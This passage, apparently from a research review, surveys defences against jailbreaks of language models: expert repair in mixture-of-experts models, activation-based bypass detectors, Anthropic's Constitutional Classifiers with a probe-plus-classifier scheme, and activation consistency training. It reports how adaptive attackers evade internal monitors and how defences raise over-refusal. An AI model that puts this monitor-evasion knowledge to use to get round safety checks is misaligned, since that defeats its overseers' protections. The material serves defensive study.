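The researchers trained only the experts with a high Δ, then froze them and trained the router to treat a bypass prompt like the plain request. Most of the improvement came from the changes to these experts. Restoring their old weights in the repaired model reduced safe replies from 100 to 31 per cent, while restoring the same number of random experts left 92 per cent safe. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised safe replies from 10 to 74 per cent.

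After training on all three kinds of prompt, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17 to 24 per cent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Full training raised it to between 50 and 97 per cent. Training on one kind of prompt often did little to make replies to the other kinds safer. Qwen3 trained only on persuasion gave safe replies to every persuasion prompt, but to only 6 per cent of the layered-fiction prompts and none of the scrambled ones. A repair can evidently close the route that one kind of prompt takes and leave other routes open.

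### Reading internal states to catch a bypass

A developer can also monitor the model's internal vectors for signs of a bypass without changing the pathway. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed the vectors from each layer into 20 numbers and trained a classifier on them to tell bypass prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier worked well in all eight models they tried, even in early layers.

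They then used the classifiers to intervene in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. For each prompt, the model skipped every layer whose classifier gave a bypass probability above 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 bypass prompts and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 harmless ones. Skipping only the attention parts blocked 61. The researchers counted broken or repetitive text as a successful block, so the method may often work by disrupting the model. Their training and test prompts also came from related collections and included no optimised attacks, so it is unclear whether the classifiers detect bypasses in general or familiar wording.

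Mehrbod and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-2-7B-chat that promotes agreement when a prompt contains an optimised suffix. They removed the circuit while the model chose its first token, then let the intact model write the rest of the answer. The model refused up to 48 per cent of one set of bypass prompts and 80 per cent of another. When the answer started with a random token instead, the model refused 28 and 30 per cent respectively, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the first token, as one would expect if safety training acts mostly there. They call the method detection, although it changes the answer instead of flagging the prompt, and they do not report how often it makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

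Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that monitor requests and answers for dangerous content. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal bypass but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and performed about as well on synthetic tests. Because it judged requests and answers separately, it could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together.

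Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. They also added a probe on the internal vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes and passes the most suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to the classifier. The final score for these is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

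Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system requires about 1 per cent extra computation, compared with 23 per cent for the earlier system. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. Backups therefore seem to help when they rely on different evidence.

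Human testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious bypass, after 30 hours, and none that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The earlier system had 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Experts outside the testing programme found universal bypasses for an intermediate version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

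These results are weak evidence about the refusal pathway itself, because a prompt may still get the model to start a harmful answer before the monitor stops it.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to most of this work is that it uses fixed sets of bypass prompts, but a real attacker can look for new ones that get past the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to each defence got past published methods, including circuit breakers.

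Prompts can also be designed to evade monitors that read a model's internal signals. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which proposes its own monitor, tested four such monitors against prompts designed to evade each one. HiddenDetect, one of the four, caught almost none of these prompts. In Llama 2, 78 per cent of them got a harmful answer without triggering it, and in Vicuna 90 per cent did. Anthropic likewise advises adaptive testing before anyone relies on its results for internal monitors that use little compute.

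HARC, circuit-limited training and ASGuard have not been tested this way, and neither have the methods of Kadali and Papalexakis or Mehrbod and colleagues. The human testers of Constitutional Classifiers++ kept adapting their prompts in response to failures.

Liang and colleagues tested their expert repair against a search that used the model's weights to find prompts that avoided the repaired experts. The search succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the untrained OLMoE, 60 per cent after full training and 12 per cent after the repair. The two trained models had looked almost equally safe on fixed prompts, so the difference between 60 and 12 per cent is some of the best evidence that internal structure affects how easily attackers find a bypass. However, this evidence comes from one kind of search on one small model, and the two kinds of training differed in more than routing. An extended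 version of the repair raised the share of safe outcomes from 20 per cent to only 45 to 55 per cent against an attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation.

The best reply to the objection comes from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They paired plain harmful requests with bypass versions and trained five reasoning models to reduce

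Σ ‖h(bypass) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h₀ is a vector in the original model and h is the matching vector in the model under training. The sum covers every layer, but typically only about six template tokens around the start of the answer. A disguised request should then produce the same internal state there as the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse. This acts on the point where Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakened the refusal signal.

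For each defended model, researchers used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write prompts that bypassed the defense. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models but almost never against three of the five defended ones. Training the model's written reasoning and answers on the same pairs also worked well against fixed prompts, but was much less reliable against the adaptive attackers. The comparison supports the pathway explanation because both methods used the same requests and differed in whether they trained the internal state or the output.

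The trained models also tended to refuse when Shah and colleagues replaced their reasoning with text that argued for complying. In Qwen3-8B, the change was largely along one direction. Subtracting it from the trained model restored most harmful answers, and adding it to the original model produced refusals. Adding it at moderate strengths caused almost no false refusals, but at the highest strength the false refusal rate reached about 21 per cent.

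General-knowledge scores stayed within a few points of the originals, but these scores do not measure over-refusal. The attacker could only write prompts and learn from the replies. Shah and colleagues did not test an attacker that could also use the model's weights, so their result is more reassuring for closed services than for models anyone can download.
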